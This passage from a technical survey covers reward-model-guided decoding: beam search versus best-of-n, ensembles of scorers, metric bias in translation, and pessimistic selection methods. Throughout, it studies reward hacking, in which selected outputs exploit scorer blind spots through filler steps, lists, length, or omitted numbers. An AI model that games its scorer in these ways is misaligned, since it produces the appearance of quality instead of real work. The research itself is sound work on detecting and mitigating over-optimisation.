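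Some of the solutions that beam search found were degenerate. One correctly worked out that 42 "baps" equal 40 "daps", then alternated between "And we're done!" and its final answer, and the PRM scored each of these steps at about 0.9. Such filler does not make a correct solution less likely to be correct, so it should do little to lower the score from a PRM that predicts correctness. Other solutions were too short, with only one or two steps. In a problem about a geometric series, the search kept the irrelevant (and false) remark that the decimal expansion of 255/512 contains no 7s. The PRM gave this remark 0.10, about the same as the steps around it.

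### How pruning compounds an error

Best-of-n uses the scorer once, on finished samples, while beam search uses it at every step. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and the base model gets each one right 70% of the time. Only 2.8% of complete samples are then correct. A search that keeps a single path and considers eight candidates per step will nearly always have a correct one available. But if the scorer picks a wrong candidate 5% of the time, the search gets all ten steps right only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

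Suppose best-of-n uses the same scorer and also picks a wrong solution 5% of the time when a correct one is available. The table shows the chance of ending with a correct solution.

| Candidates | Best-of-n | Search step by step |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 19% | 60% |
| 32 | 57% | 60% |
| 256 | 95% | 60% |

Best-of-n usually has no correct solution to choose when there are few candidates. With many, it nearly always has one, while the search still makes ten choices that could each go wrong. Assuming a fixed error rate overstates how well best-of-n does, since a scorer will more often miss a correct solution when there are many wrong ones. It can also overstate how well the search does, because scorers tend to be less reliable early in a solution.

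Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, give the general form. If the chance of losing every viable path at step t is δ_t, the chance of failing somewhere in T steps is

1 − (1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂) … (1 − δ_T)

Keeping several paths makes each δ_t smaller. A beam of four loses the last viable path only if at least four bad candidates outscore every good one. But the risks still compound over the length of the solution. Generating more candidates makes a viable one more likely to appear, but it also gives the scorer more bad ones to overrate.

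### Does guided search still lose its advantage?

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found the same crossover with two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath. They tested a PRM and a scorer that predicts whether a partial solution will reach the right answer, using problems from MATH and the easier GSM8K. With one finished solution per problem, guided search beat unguided sampling, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. With 32, it trailed in every setting, by about 5 to 10 points on GSM8K and 20 to 30 on MATH. Guided search did worse even though it used more computation, considering eight candidates per step for each solution it finished.

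Yu and colleagues measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct. This is the right measure if a program can check every solution, as with formal proofs. Otherwise, one solution must still be selected, and high coverage does not guarantee that it will be correct. Coverage also favours unguided sampling because the samples are independent, whereas solutions from a beam search often start with the same text.

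This may explain why their results on difficulty seem to contradict those of Snell and colleagues. With 32 solutions, PRM-guided search trailed unguided sampling by 12 points on the easiest level of MATH and by 38 to 44 on the three hardest. Unguided sampling may find a rare correct solution to a hard problem, which raises coverage, but best-of-n would still have to select it. On easy problems, both methods can approach full coverage, which leaves little room for a gap.

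In search guided by the scorer that predicts final success, between 77% and 89% of failures occurred because the program pruned every valid partial solution it had. Yu and colleagues counted a partial solution as valid if the base model could complete it correctly within 4 or 16 attempts, so some may have been counted because of a lucky guess.

A newer model and scorer narrowed the gap, but search still had no advantage. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its PRM on 23 mathematics benchmarks, using only small budgets. Best-of-8 was right 72.7% of the time and the best beam search 71.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant, though the search generated many more tokens. At least one of the eight samples was correct 79.8% of the time, so the PRM sometimes passed over a correct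 answer in best-of-8 too. The correlation between the PRM's score and correctness was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but 0.37 ten steps earlier.

A scorer can also fail on an unfamiliar kind of task. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), a 72-billion-parameter mathematics PRM guided a beam search for data-analysis tasks. Accuracy fell from 33.6% to 30.9%, then rose to 32.4%, as the budget grew. Best-of-n accuracy with the same PRM also fell, from 31.3% with 8 samples to 29.1% with 16, so pruning was not the only problem. A 4-billion-parameter PRM trained for data analysis did better with both methods. *AgentPRM* (2025) likewise reports steadier gains from extra computation with a scorer designed for its tasks.

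Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, tried to calculate how many candidates a scorer can handle. In their model, exactly one of n candidates is right. Its quality is higher than that of the others by Δ, and the scorer adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The highest-scoring wrong candidate benefits from the winner's curse and is expected to overtake the right one when n exceeds roughly

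1 + exp( Δ² / 2σ² )

The limit is about 3 candidates if Δ equals σ, 8 if it is twice σ, and 91 if it is three times σ. A small improvement in the scorer therefore allows a much larger search. But in this model every additional candidate is wrong, so accuracy has to fall as n rises. If a fixed share of new candidates were right, this kind of noise would never make a larger pool harmful.

Their experiments show how much the scorer matters. On 5,975 questions in ten subjects, they ran beam search with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, keeping up to four paths and considering up to 16 candidates per step. With a process reward model (PRM) as the scorer, accuracy rose by 3.4 to 8.9 percentage points. When they used the base model's own perplexity instead, one model's accuracy hardly changed and the other two lost 3.9 and 5.4 points. They did not test wider beams because a single run on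 one subject took about a week on one graphics card.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) still supports the advice that Snell and colleagues gave in 2024, recommending beam search for hard questions with few samples and best-of-n for simple tasks with many. However, *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) argues that the best method also depends on the reward model, which in a guided search influences both what the base model writes and which answer is chosen.

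Beam search also has a large theoretical advantage over best-of-n, but only under strong assumptions. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version that ranks prefixes by the base model's own probabilities and uses a reward model only at the end. The number of samples it needs can grow far more slowly with length than for best-of-n. The proof assumes that the right answer's prefix is always the base model's most probable one, so choosing the most probable token at each step would also find the answer. Without this assumption, a search that keeps one path can discard the right answer at least three quarters of the time, however many samples it draws.

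### Pruning less greedily

Yu and colleagues chose the surviving paths at random, favouring those with high scores. This raised the rate at which the search kept at least one valid path by 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points. On MATH, the gain was largest when the choice was almost uniform. The result may reflect the value of variety as much as the quality of the scorer, since only one of the eight paths kept had to be valid.

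Joo and Klabjan's remedy, maximin search, also favours variety. It assumes that a scorer makes similar errors on similar texts and chooses the set of prefixes that maximises

(sum of scores) − B √( Σ K_ij )

where K_ij measures the similarity of prefixes i and j from 0 to 1, the sum covers every pair in the set (including each prefix with itself), and B reflects how large the errors may be. Two identical prefixes incur a penalty of 2B, and two unrelated ones about 1.4B. The search therefore keeps a near-copy only if its score is enough to make up the difference. Without retraining the scorer, this improved on ordinary PRM-guided search by 17–35% on average, and it beat all the methods they compared it with in 14 of 16 settings.

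Rohatgi and colleagues let the program undo earlier choices. To show why this is necessary, they consider a base model that writes the letters a, b and c at random, and a task that forbids c. Correct output has a and b equally often. If the scorer overrates every prefix that ends in a by 10%, token-by-token sampling writes a 52.4% of the time. A text of 10,000 letters would then have about 5,240 a's, while a correct sample would rarely have more than 5,100, so the small error at each step leads the program to write almost only texts that correct sampling would rarely produce.

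The sampling method VGB takes a random walk in which each move either adds a token or erases the last one. If the scorer overrates a prefix, the walk is more likely to enter that prefix but also more likely to back out of it. In the long run, every complete text appears with its correct probability, even if the scores of the prefixes are wrong. This guarantee requires accurate scores for complete texts, so backtracking cannot correct a scorer that overrates bad finished answers. VGB reproduced the target distribution better than simpler sampling methods on tasks such as balancing brackets and writing test cases for Python programs.

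## Combining several scorers

A text that exploits one scorer's mistake may get a low score from another scorer with different weaknesses. An ensemble is a set of scorers that all rate the same text, and the decoding procedure combines their ratings into one score. For scores r₁, …, r_k, the usual rules are

mean = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k

minimum = the lowest of r₁, …, r_k

mean minus variance = mean − c · variance

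The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and c sets how heavily disagreement counts. The table applies the rules to four texts, with c = 0.5.

| Text | Three scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 0.80, 0.70, 0.75 | 0.750 | 0.70 | 0.749 |
| Fools two scorers | 0.99, 0.30, 0.95 | 0.747 | 0.30 | 0.697 |
| Better, but one scorer underrates it | 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 | 0.817 | 0.60 | 0.805 |
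| Fools all three | 0.95, 0.96, 0.97 | 0.960 | 0.95 | 0.960 |

The genuine text and the text that fools two scorers have nearly equal means. The mean would have favoured the latter if the third scorer had given it 0.32 instead of 0.30. The minimum clearly rejects it, but also rejects the better text because of one low score. Mean minus variance gets both cases right here. The median, which some researchers use, would pick the text that fools two scorers over the genuine one, since those two rate it above 0.9. Every rule picks the text that fools all three scorers.

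The rules also assume the scorers use the same scale. A reward model trained on pairs of answers learns only the difference between their scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change its training loss. The mean still ranks the candidates correctly after such a shift, but the minimum may follow whichever scorer gives the lowest numbers. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, therefore added a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

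An ensemble helps more when its members have different blind spots. In the earlier example, one text in 1,000 was worthless but got the top score, and choosing the highest-scoring of 1,000 samples returned such a text 63% of the time. If a second scorer has an equally large but independent blind spot, only one text in a million is worthless and gets the top score from both, so the minimum rule returns a worthless text about 0.1% of the time. But if half of the texts in the first scorer's blind spot also get the top score from every other scorer, the rule returns a worthless text about 39% of the time, however many scorers there are.

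### Five scorers with different seeds

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested the three rules in a setup like that of Gao and colleagues. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the gold score and labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. They then trained proxy scorers of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters on these labels. In a second version, they reversed 25% of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

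Each ensemble had five members, which started from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same data. They differed only in the random seed, which determined the initial values of the final scoring layer and the order of the training examples.

The best-of-n experiments used scorers of 44 million parameters and up to 12,500 samples per prompt, which took about 700 A100 GPU hours. All three combination rules (the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus variance) raised the final gold score over the average single scorer, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The mean over-optimised when the labels were noisy, but the other two rules showed no over-optimisation. These gains are measured at the largest n, where over-optimisation hurts a single scorer most, so a single scorer with a smaller n would probably have achieved part of them.

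Over-optimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. Taking the minimum score or the mean minus the variance reduced it, but did not eliminate it until Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. With a single scorer, eliminating over-optimisation required a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the gold score considerably.

They also tracked how much the members disagreed during training. With noisy labels, the variance of the members' scores rose about 2.5 times under the mean rule but only about 20% under mean minus variance. So under the mean rule, the model had moved towards texts that some members rated much higher than others, as expected if it was exploiting individual scorers.

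Adding a fourth scorer to the ensemble improved the results noticeably, but adding a fifth made little difference. Ensembles also helped when the scorers were larger or had more training data, so the benefit was not limited to weak scorers.

### Why shared pretraining matters

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and came to a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five copies of each size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. Fine-tuning each copy five times per task gave 25 scorers for each task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries consistent with a source document.

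On ordinary test data, the 25 scorers were almost equally accurate, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. But when one scorer selected texts by best-of-n, scorers from other pretraining runs gave those texts much lower scores than it had. Scorers from the same run gave them higher scores than those from other runs did. Increasing the scorers' size did not close this gap. With 16 candidates, two scorers from different runs ranked different candidates first more than half the time.

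The likely reason is that the preference data do not specify how to score unusual text. Pretraining determines which features of a text a scorer can easily use, so scorers trained from the same pretrained model tend to score unusual text in the same way. Their agreement on such text is therefore weak evidence that the score is right.

Separate pretraining helped on the Reddit task. With scorers of 3 billion parameters and the mean rule, separately pretrained ensembles won 90% of comparisons with the unsteered model, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning and an average of 85.3% for single scorers. The judge was a larger T5 model trained on the same preferences, so it might share the scorers' errors. PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on the preference data, was also used as a judge. By its ratings, separately pretrained ensembles were significantly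 better than the other ensembles for Reddit summaries chosen from 64 samples. For assistant replies chosen from 32, the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly, but both beat single scorers.

In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, the mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse, which seems to conflict with Coste and colleagues' results. But Coste and colleagues went up to 12,500 samples, while Eisenstein and colleagues stopped at 64 and used mostly much larger scorers. With their smaller scorers, the conservative rules did slightly better than the mean on Reddit summaries. A conservative rule probably helps only when the scorers are noisy and the search is long enough to exploit their errors.

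Some faults survived even in the separately pretrained ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues found them by training models against ensembles of 770-million-parameter scorers with reinforcement learning:

- About half of the assistant's answers came to contain lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data, whether people had preferred or rejected them.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage that they shared with the original post.
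- Summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers. A summary with no numbers cannot get one wrong.

In each case, all the members rewarded the change, so no combination rule could have detected it. An ensemble's uncertainty estimates tend to be good near its training examples, but further away all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

These faults came from training, but decoding could produce some of them too. If 8% of a base model's answers were lists, 16 samples would include at least one list 74% of the time, and an ensemble that scores lists too highly could then select one.

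### How many independent scorers is an ensemble worth?

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express the effect of shared errors as a formula. If k scorers have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, the error of their mean has the same variance as that of

k / ( 1 + (k − 1) ρ )

independent scorers. With ρ = 0.5, five scorers are worth 1.7 independent ones, and no number of scorers is worth more than two. In a test with reward models from several families, four were worth about 1.5. Afrin and Shihab measured the errors against another learned scorer, though, and they prove that random noise in such a reference looks exactly like an error that all the scorers share. The true figure may therefore be somewhat higher.

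Disagreement between scorers cannot reveal an error they all share. Suppose every scorer overrates long answers by one point. The scores are the same as they would be if long answers really were one point better, so finding the error takes outside evidence, such as human ratings or answers that a program can check. Subtracting the variance of the scores from their mean does not help, because a shared error adds nothing to the variance.

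*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, as an ensemble grows, steering with its mean score approaches the result of steering with the true reward, provided that the members' errors average out to zero. If the members share a bias, it approaches the result of steering with the biased score.

If scorers are correlated, the combining rule could give less weight to those that duplicate one another. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) does this when combining language models and reward models during decoding, but has tested it only in proof-of-concept experiments. Afrin and Shihab tried weights based on the correlations between five scorers, along with several other rules, on 120 school mathematics problems with 32 candidate answers each. Taking the mean score picked a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems. Taking the minimum, using the correlation-based weights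 and penalising disagreement each picked one for 10.8%, a difference of one problem. Combining all five scorers raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over the average for single scorers. The base model solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so the test could not have detected small differences between rules.

### Two sentiment classifiers in MuCoLa

Members can also differ in their training data. Kumar and colleagues tried this with MuCoLa, using one classifier trained on film reviews and another trained on Yelp reviews of businesses. MuCoLa revises a whole draft until it passes a threshold set for each classifier, so, as with the minimum rule, a high score from one can't make up for a low score from the other. The table gives the results for texts of 20 tokens. A held-out classifier trained on 15 datasets, the broadest of the three used for testing, judged the sentiment.

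| Classifier used in steering | Judged positive | Perplexity | Distinct single words | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 88.0% | 27.9 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Yelp reviews | 83.0% | 32.2 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Both | 96.0% | 28.9 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

Using both classifiers raised the share of positive texts by 8 percentage points over the better single one, with similar perplexity. The share also rose clearly on the two narrower held-out classifiers, to 93.7% on the one for film reviews and 91.0% on the one for Yelp reviews. A text that relies on film-review vocabulary is less likely to pass a Yelp classifier, which would explain the improvement. But two tests are also stricter than one, and a stricter threshold on a single classifier might have achieved some of the same gain. The share of distinct three-word sequences fell, although the share of distinct single words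 rose slightly. Kumar and colleagues considered the loss of variety acceptable in return for better control.

### Metric bias in machine translation

One test with human raters comes from translation. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) drew 128 translations of each passage from Gemini 1.0 Pro and used automatic quality metrics to choose among them. Some metrics score a translation against the source text, and choosing the highest-scoring translation is then ordinary best-of-n. Others need a reference translation, which is not available during decoding. For these, minimum Bayes risk decoding scores each candidate using all the samples as references and picks the one with the highest average score.

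On every metric, the translations chosen with that metric scored best. Related metrics showed a similar bias. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, had a MetricX error score of 1.58. Choosing translations with MetricX, a neural network trained to predict translation quality, lowered this to 0.66. It also raised the score on XCOMET-XXL, another neural metric, from 82.3 to 85.5, but BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, fell from 26.4 to 18.1.

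BLEU can fall without the translations getting worse, since a good translation can use different words from the reference. Kovacs and colleagues therefore asked people to mark errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. Choosing translations with a single metric generally did not improve on greedy decoding. In four combinations of metric and language pair, the translations were significantly worse, even though neural metrics other than the one used in decoding rated them significantly better.

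One Chinese passage says that a seller has not shipped an item but can ship it in the afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both selected a translation saying that the seller did not have the item in stock. The translation reads well, but the human rater marked a serious accuracy error. Two other neural metrics scored it lower than they scored the greedy translation, and an ensemble that included them selected a correct translation.

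Kovacs and colleagues found that choosing outputs with a single metric tended to improve style, as well as fluency in well-resourced languages, at the expense of accuracy. They suggest this is partly because metrics like MetricX compare a candidate only with the other samples, not with the source. If many samples contain the same invented detail, a candidate that includes it matches them well.

To combine metrics, they ranked the 128 candidates by each metric and chose the one with the best average rank, so the metrics' different scales did not matter. The most successful ensemble mixed neural metrics with ones that count shared words or characters. Human raters found significantly fewer or less serious errors in its translations than in greedy ones, and it did best in five of the six language pairs. On Chinese product manuals, its human error score was 1.58, compared with 1.70 for greedy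 decoding and 2.60 for MetricX. On Chinese news, greedy decoding did better, with a score of 3.56 compared with 3.90 for both the ensemble and MetricX. Only one person rated each translation, and all the translations came from one system. A later paper, *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025), studies the same problem under the name "metric interference".

Comparing 128 candidates with 128 references takes 16,384 comparisons per metric. Kovacs and colleagues also tested first reducing the list to 32 candidates with metrics that need no reference. Comparing only these with one another would take 1,024 comparisons for each remaining metric. An ensemble of ten metrics would take less computation than one metric applied to the full list.

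### What an ensemble costs during decoding

Using five separate scorers instead of one multiplies the scoring by five, so choosing the best of 100 samples takes 500 scorer passes instead of 100. Generating the samples takes the same amount of compute either way. Under the minimum rule, the program can skip some of these passes. Once some candidate has a minimum of 0.70, the program can discard any other candidate as soon as one scorer rates it below 0.70, without running the remaining scorers. The extra scoring is a bigger obstacle when a method scores each candidate for the next token. With 20 candidates per token, five scorers must produce 100 scores for each token of text.

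Running several separate reward models also takes a lot of memory. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten separate reward models based on a 2-billion-parameter language model used about 90 gigabytes. Ten scoring layers, or heads, on one shared model used 9.34 gigabytes and produced all ten scores in a single pass.

Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, had already tested three such heads with the minimum rule. A model trained against them with reinforcement learning reached gold scores similar to those of a model trained against three separate scorers. But the heads share everything except the final layer, so Eisenstein and colleagues' findings suggest that they will also share most blind spots. The test was less likely to reveal these shared errors because the gold scorer came from the same model family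 as the proxies.

Merging scorers is another way to score text in one pass. Fu and Xue (2025), in *UMM-RM*, copied parts of a fine-tuned language model into eight "experts", trained them together on human preferences so that they specialised, and then averaged their weights into a single reward model of the original size. In reinforcement learning with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the merged models that had used four or six specialised experts at a time before merging generally reached higher gold scores than ensembles of four separate scorers, but the gold score still declined after its peak. These scorers were weak, however. The best merged one agreed with human choices only 58% to 61% of the time on three test sets, where guessing would score 50%. Merging also leaves only one score, so a decoding procedure can no longer check whether the experts disagree.

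| Design | Scoring passes per text | Memory | What the members share |
|---|---|---|---|
| k separate scorers | k | k models | Possibly only training data |
| k adapters (small sets of added weights) on one model | k | Little more than one model | The pretrained weights |
| k heads on one model | 1 | About one model | Everything but the final layers |
| k experts merged into one scorer | 1 | One model | Everything, after merging |

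*RewardUQ* (2026) compared ensembles of heads and of adapters with two other ways of estimating a scorer's uncertainty. No method was best on every dataset and model size. The size of the underlying model and its previous training mattered most. Heads on a fixed model worked much better if that model had already been trained to predict human preferences, while adapters depended less on the model they started from. The comparison used ordinary preference data, so it does not show which designs would remain reliable when a decoding procedure exploits their errors.

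## Penalising what the scorer does not know: conservative and pessimistic scores

When every scorer in an ensemble overrates the same text, their scores agree, so comparing them does not reveal the error. A text's dissimilarity to the training data can be a better warning, because scorers are least reliable on text unlike any they were trained on. A decoding procedure can therefore penalise such text even when its score is high. This is pessimism, a principle from offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a fixed record of past decisions and cannot test new ones. Decoding has a similar limitation because people cannot rate every draft.

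Developers can build pessimism into the scorer's training, into the distribution from which they sample, or into the score of each text.

### Training the scorer on its own mistakes

*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) addresses engineering design. In a typical problem, the goal is to find a better design given thousands of past designs and their measured values. The usual approach is to train a model f to predict the value, then follow its gradient to a design with a high prediction. The resulting design is often bad or even invalid, because the search has found an input whose value the model overestimates.

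A conservative objective model runs the same search during training:

1. The program takes a design from the data and follows the current model's gradient for 50 steps.
2. It adjusts the model to give the resulting design a lower score.
3. It also raises the scores of designs in the data, so that the model does not underrate everything, and keeps fitting the measured values y.

The loss is

½ E_data[ (f(x) − y)² ] + α ( E_search[f(x)] − E_data[f(x)] )

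where E_data is the average over the data, E_search is the average over the designs that the search finds, and α sets the degree of conservatism. If the model could set every score separately, the best score for a design in the data would be

f(x) = y − α ( s(x)/d(x) − 1 )

where d(x) is the design's share of the data and s(x) its share of the search results. A design that is three times as common in the search results as in the data gets 2α less than its measured value. One that the search never reaches gets α more. For a design that is absent from the data, nothing in the loss itself stops the score from falling, except that the network must give similar designs similar scores.

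The model still overrates some designs if α is too small, and the search never leaves the data if α is too large. Trabucco and colleagues therefore adjust α automatically, much as MuCoLa adjusts its multiplier, so that the search results score on average at most τ above the data. They set τ to half a standard deviation for designs made of continuous numbers and two standard deviations for sequences. They report that a higher τ made the search more stable, although it allows more overrating.

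They tested seven tasks, measuring the true value of 128 proposed designs for each method. By the best of the 128, the conservative model was at or near the top on four tasks, and it was the only method to beat the best design in the data on all seven. Its average normalised value was 0.985, compared with 0.852 for the next best method, a gradient search on the mean of an ensemble. The median design gives a better idea of what a single attempt would produce:

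| Task | Best in the data | Plain gradient search | Ensemble mean | Conservative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body of an ant-like robot | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.187 | 0.519 |
| Body of a four-legged robot | 0.884 | 0.509 | 0.748 | 0.885 |
| Controller for a hopping robot | 1.000 | 0.092 | 0.243 | 0.375 |
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.476 | 0.469 | 0.386 |
| Eight-letter DNA sequence | 0.439 | 0.609 | 0.616 | 0.497 |

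On the robots, plain search produced much worse designs than the data already contained, and conservatism prevented much of the damage. On the last two tasks, it made the median design worse. There are only 65,536 possible eight-letter DNA sequences, so a search can't stray very far, and the plain model's predictions about new sequences were evidently good enough to follow. (For the superconductors, a learned model also supplied the "true" values.)

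Plain gradient search over-optimised in the familiar way. It could reach good designs if stopped after the right number of steps, but with more steps the designs soon got worse. The conservative model's designs stayed good for longer. Trabucco and colleagues also proved that, with a large enough α and under several assumptions, the model does not, on average, overrate the designs found by its training search. They therefore used the same 50 steps in training and in the final search. A different kind of search could still find errors that training never corrected.

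None of the seven tasks involved text. Bukharin and colleagues' method of generating bad answers that a reward model rates highly could supply the examples for step 2. But a scorer has to be trained to be conservative, so this approach doesn't help someone steering with a reward model that another organisation has already trained.

### Limiting how far selection can go

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, left the scorer alone and changed the distribution of the output. Their method, InferenceTimePessimism, aims for

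q(x) = p(x) · max( 0, (r(x) − c)/β )

where p is the base model, r is the proxy score, β sets the degree of pessimism, and the cut-off c makes the probabilities add up to one. Texts that score below c never appear. Above c, a text's probability grows in proportion to its excess score, whereas in the tilted distribution it grows exponentially.

The difference matters most for texts with extreme scores. In an earlier example, rare faulty texts that scored 5 points above all others made up 13% of the tilted distribution at a control strength of 1 and 96% at a strength of 2. Under the linear rule, they make up 0.6% at β = 1 and 1.1% at β = ½.

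This q is the distribution with the highest average score after a charge of β times the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(q ‖ p) = ½ Σ p(x) ( q(x)/p(x) − 1 )²

Because the chi-squared divergence squares the probability ratio, it heavily penalises raising a very rare text's probability by a large factor. Kwa and colleagues' result on heavy tails shows why this is useful. In the example given for that result, a steered model made an extreme text ten million times as likely. This change gave a KL divergence below 0.0002 but a chi-squared divergence of about 50.

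The algorithm works as follows:

1. The base model writes N texts, and the scorer rates them.
2. The program finds the cut-off c at which the average of max(0, (r − c)/β) over these texts is 1.
3. It goes through another N texts in order and accepts each one with probability (r − c)/(r_max − c), or zero if the score is below c. Here r_max is the highest score possible.
4. It returns the first text it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns one more ordinary sample.

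Suppose five texts score 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and the highest possible score is 1. With β = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.467, and the three highest-scoring texts have acceptance probabilities of 6%, 25% and 62.5%. If the program keeps drawing from texts like these until it accepts one, it returns the top text two thirds of the time. Raising β to 0.3 lowers the cut-off to 0.2 and the top text's share to 40%.

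Here β alone sets the strength of selection, whereas in best-of-n the number of samples sets both the strength and the search effort. More samples give a better estimate of c and a better chance of accepting a text, but they don't change the target distribution. Soft best-of-n also keeps its target fixed, but it may need far more samples to approximate it. With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, the linear rule needs on the order of 1/β = 20 samples, times a logarithmic factor, while rejection sampling from the exponential distribution could need e²⁰, or about 500 million.

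### Coverage and the guarantee

The guarantee depends on how much probability the base model already gives to good texts. Huang and colleagues express this with a coverage coefficient. For a distribution q that someone would like to match, it is

C = Σ q(x) · q(x)/p(x)

or the average factor by which q makes its own texts more likely than the base model does. If good answers make up 1% of the base model's output, and q simply returns one of those, each becomes 100 times as likely, so C = 100. A lower C means better coverage. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) likewise makes coverage a precondition for this whole family of methods, since sampling can only find good texts that the base model writes with some regularity.

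Coverage also limits how wrong the scorer can be. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of its scores on the base model's ordinary output. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

average error on texts from q ≤ √C · ε

If ε is 0.02 and C is 100, the average error on the selected texts is at most 0.2, ten times the typical error on ordinary text. Since C equals 1 + 2χ²(q ‖ p), penalising the chi-squared divergence directly limits this worst-case error.

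Huang and colleagues proved that, once N is large enough, the method's average true quality falls short of the target's by no more than a constant times

√C · ε + βC + ε²/β

If β is too large, the method is too conservative and the second term dominates. If β is too small, the method relies too heavily on the scorer and the third term dominates. At β = ε/√C, all three terms equal √C · ε. They also proved that any method with the same access to the base model and the scorer must, in some cases, fall short by at least a quarter of that amount. Best-of-n can leave a shortfall of order ε^(2/3) even with the ideal number of samples. Ignoring constants and coverage, when ε = 0.001 this shortfall is 0.01, compared with 0.001 for the penalised method.

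The claim in the paper's summary that performance "does not degrade with N" is stronger than the theorem. For a fixed β, the limit on the shortfall holds however many samples the program draws. But quality that starts above the guaranteed level can still fall to that level as N grows, as the paper notes in a footnote. In practice, nobody knows C or ε for a given prompt, so choosing β requires labels of true quality, as does HedgeTune.

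### A good scorer makes pessimism costly

Huang and colleagues compared their method with best-of-n on mathematics and chemistry questions, using several small base models and about 20,000 answers per question. The table shows the relative change in accuracy from the unsteered model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The weak scorer is a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model from the OpenAssistant project, and the strong one is ArmoRM, which is several times larger.

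| Base model | Weak scorer, best of 8,192 | Weak scorer, pessimism | Strong scorer, best of 8,192 | Strong scorer, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +0.3% | +5.9% | +4.8% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +5.2% | +30.5% | +29.7% |

With the weak scorer, pessimism turned a loss into a small gain every time. With the strong one, it lowered accuracy slightly for three base models and substantially for Mistral-7B. The comparison also gives pessimism an advantage, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for it but fixed the number of samples for best-of-n at 8,192. When they also chose the best number of samples for best-of-n, the two methods performed about equally well.

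Their theory predicts this tie when answers are either right or wrong. The ideal distribution then raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so the average factor equals the largest one, and best-of-n with a well-chosen n is already close to optimal. They expected a clearer advantage when quality is a matter of degree, such as when a grader checks a whole proof instead of its final answer. Their only test on an open-ended task was a preliminary study with 128 questions from AlpacaEval 2.0.

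### Subtracting a prediction error

Yu, Wu and Block, in *From Curiosity to Caution*, apply pessimism to each text separately. They adapted a technique that reinforcement learning uses for the opposite purpose. A program exploring a game can train a small network to predict some fixed function of what it sees. Where the prediction is poor, the situation is probably new, and the program earns a bonus for curiosity. Caution turns the bonus into a penalty:

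cautious score = r(x) − λ ‖P(x) − T(x)‖²

T(x) is the reward model's internal representation of the text after its tenth layer. P is a smaller network trained to predict this representation, using answers that the base model wrote to training questions. It needs no labels, because the reward model supplies the values to predict. If an answer resembles the training answers, the prediction should be accurate and the penalty small. Computing the penalty takes about as much computation as computing the score.

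The 2026 experiment used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the base model, a small OpenAssistant reward model, and up to 512 samples per question. Yu, Wu and Block trained the predictor only on GSM8K, then tested it on GSM8K, the harder MATH-500, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The peak is the highest accuracy reached at any number of samples.

| Selection by | GSM8K: peak | GSM8K: 512 samples | MATH-500: peak | MATH-500: 512 samples | BIG-Bench Hard: peak | BIG-Bench Hard: 512 samples |
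|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6% | 81.1% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |
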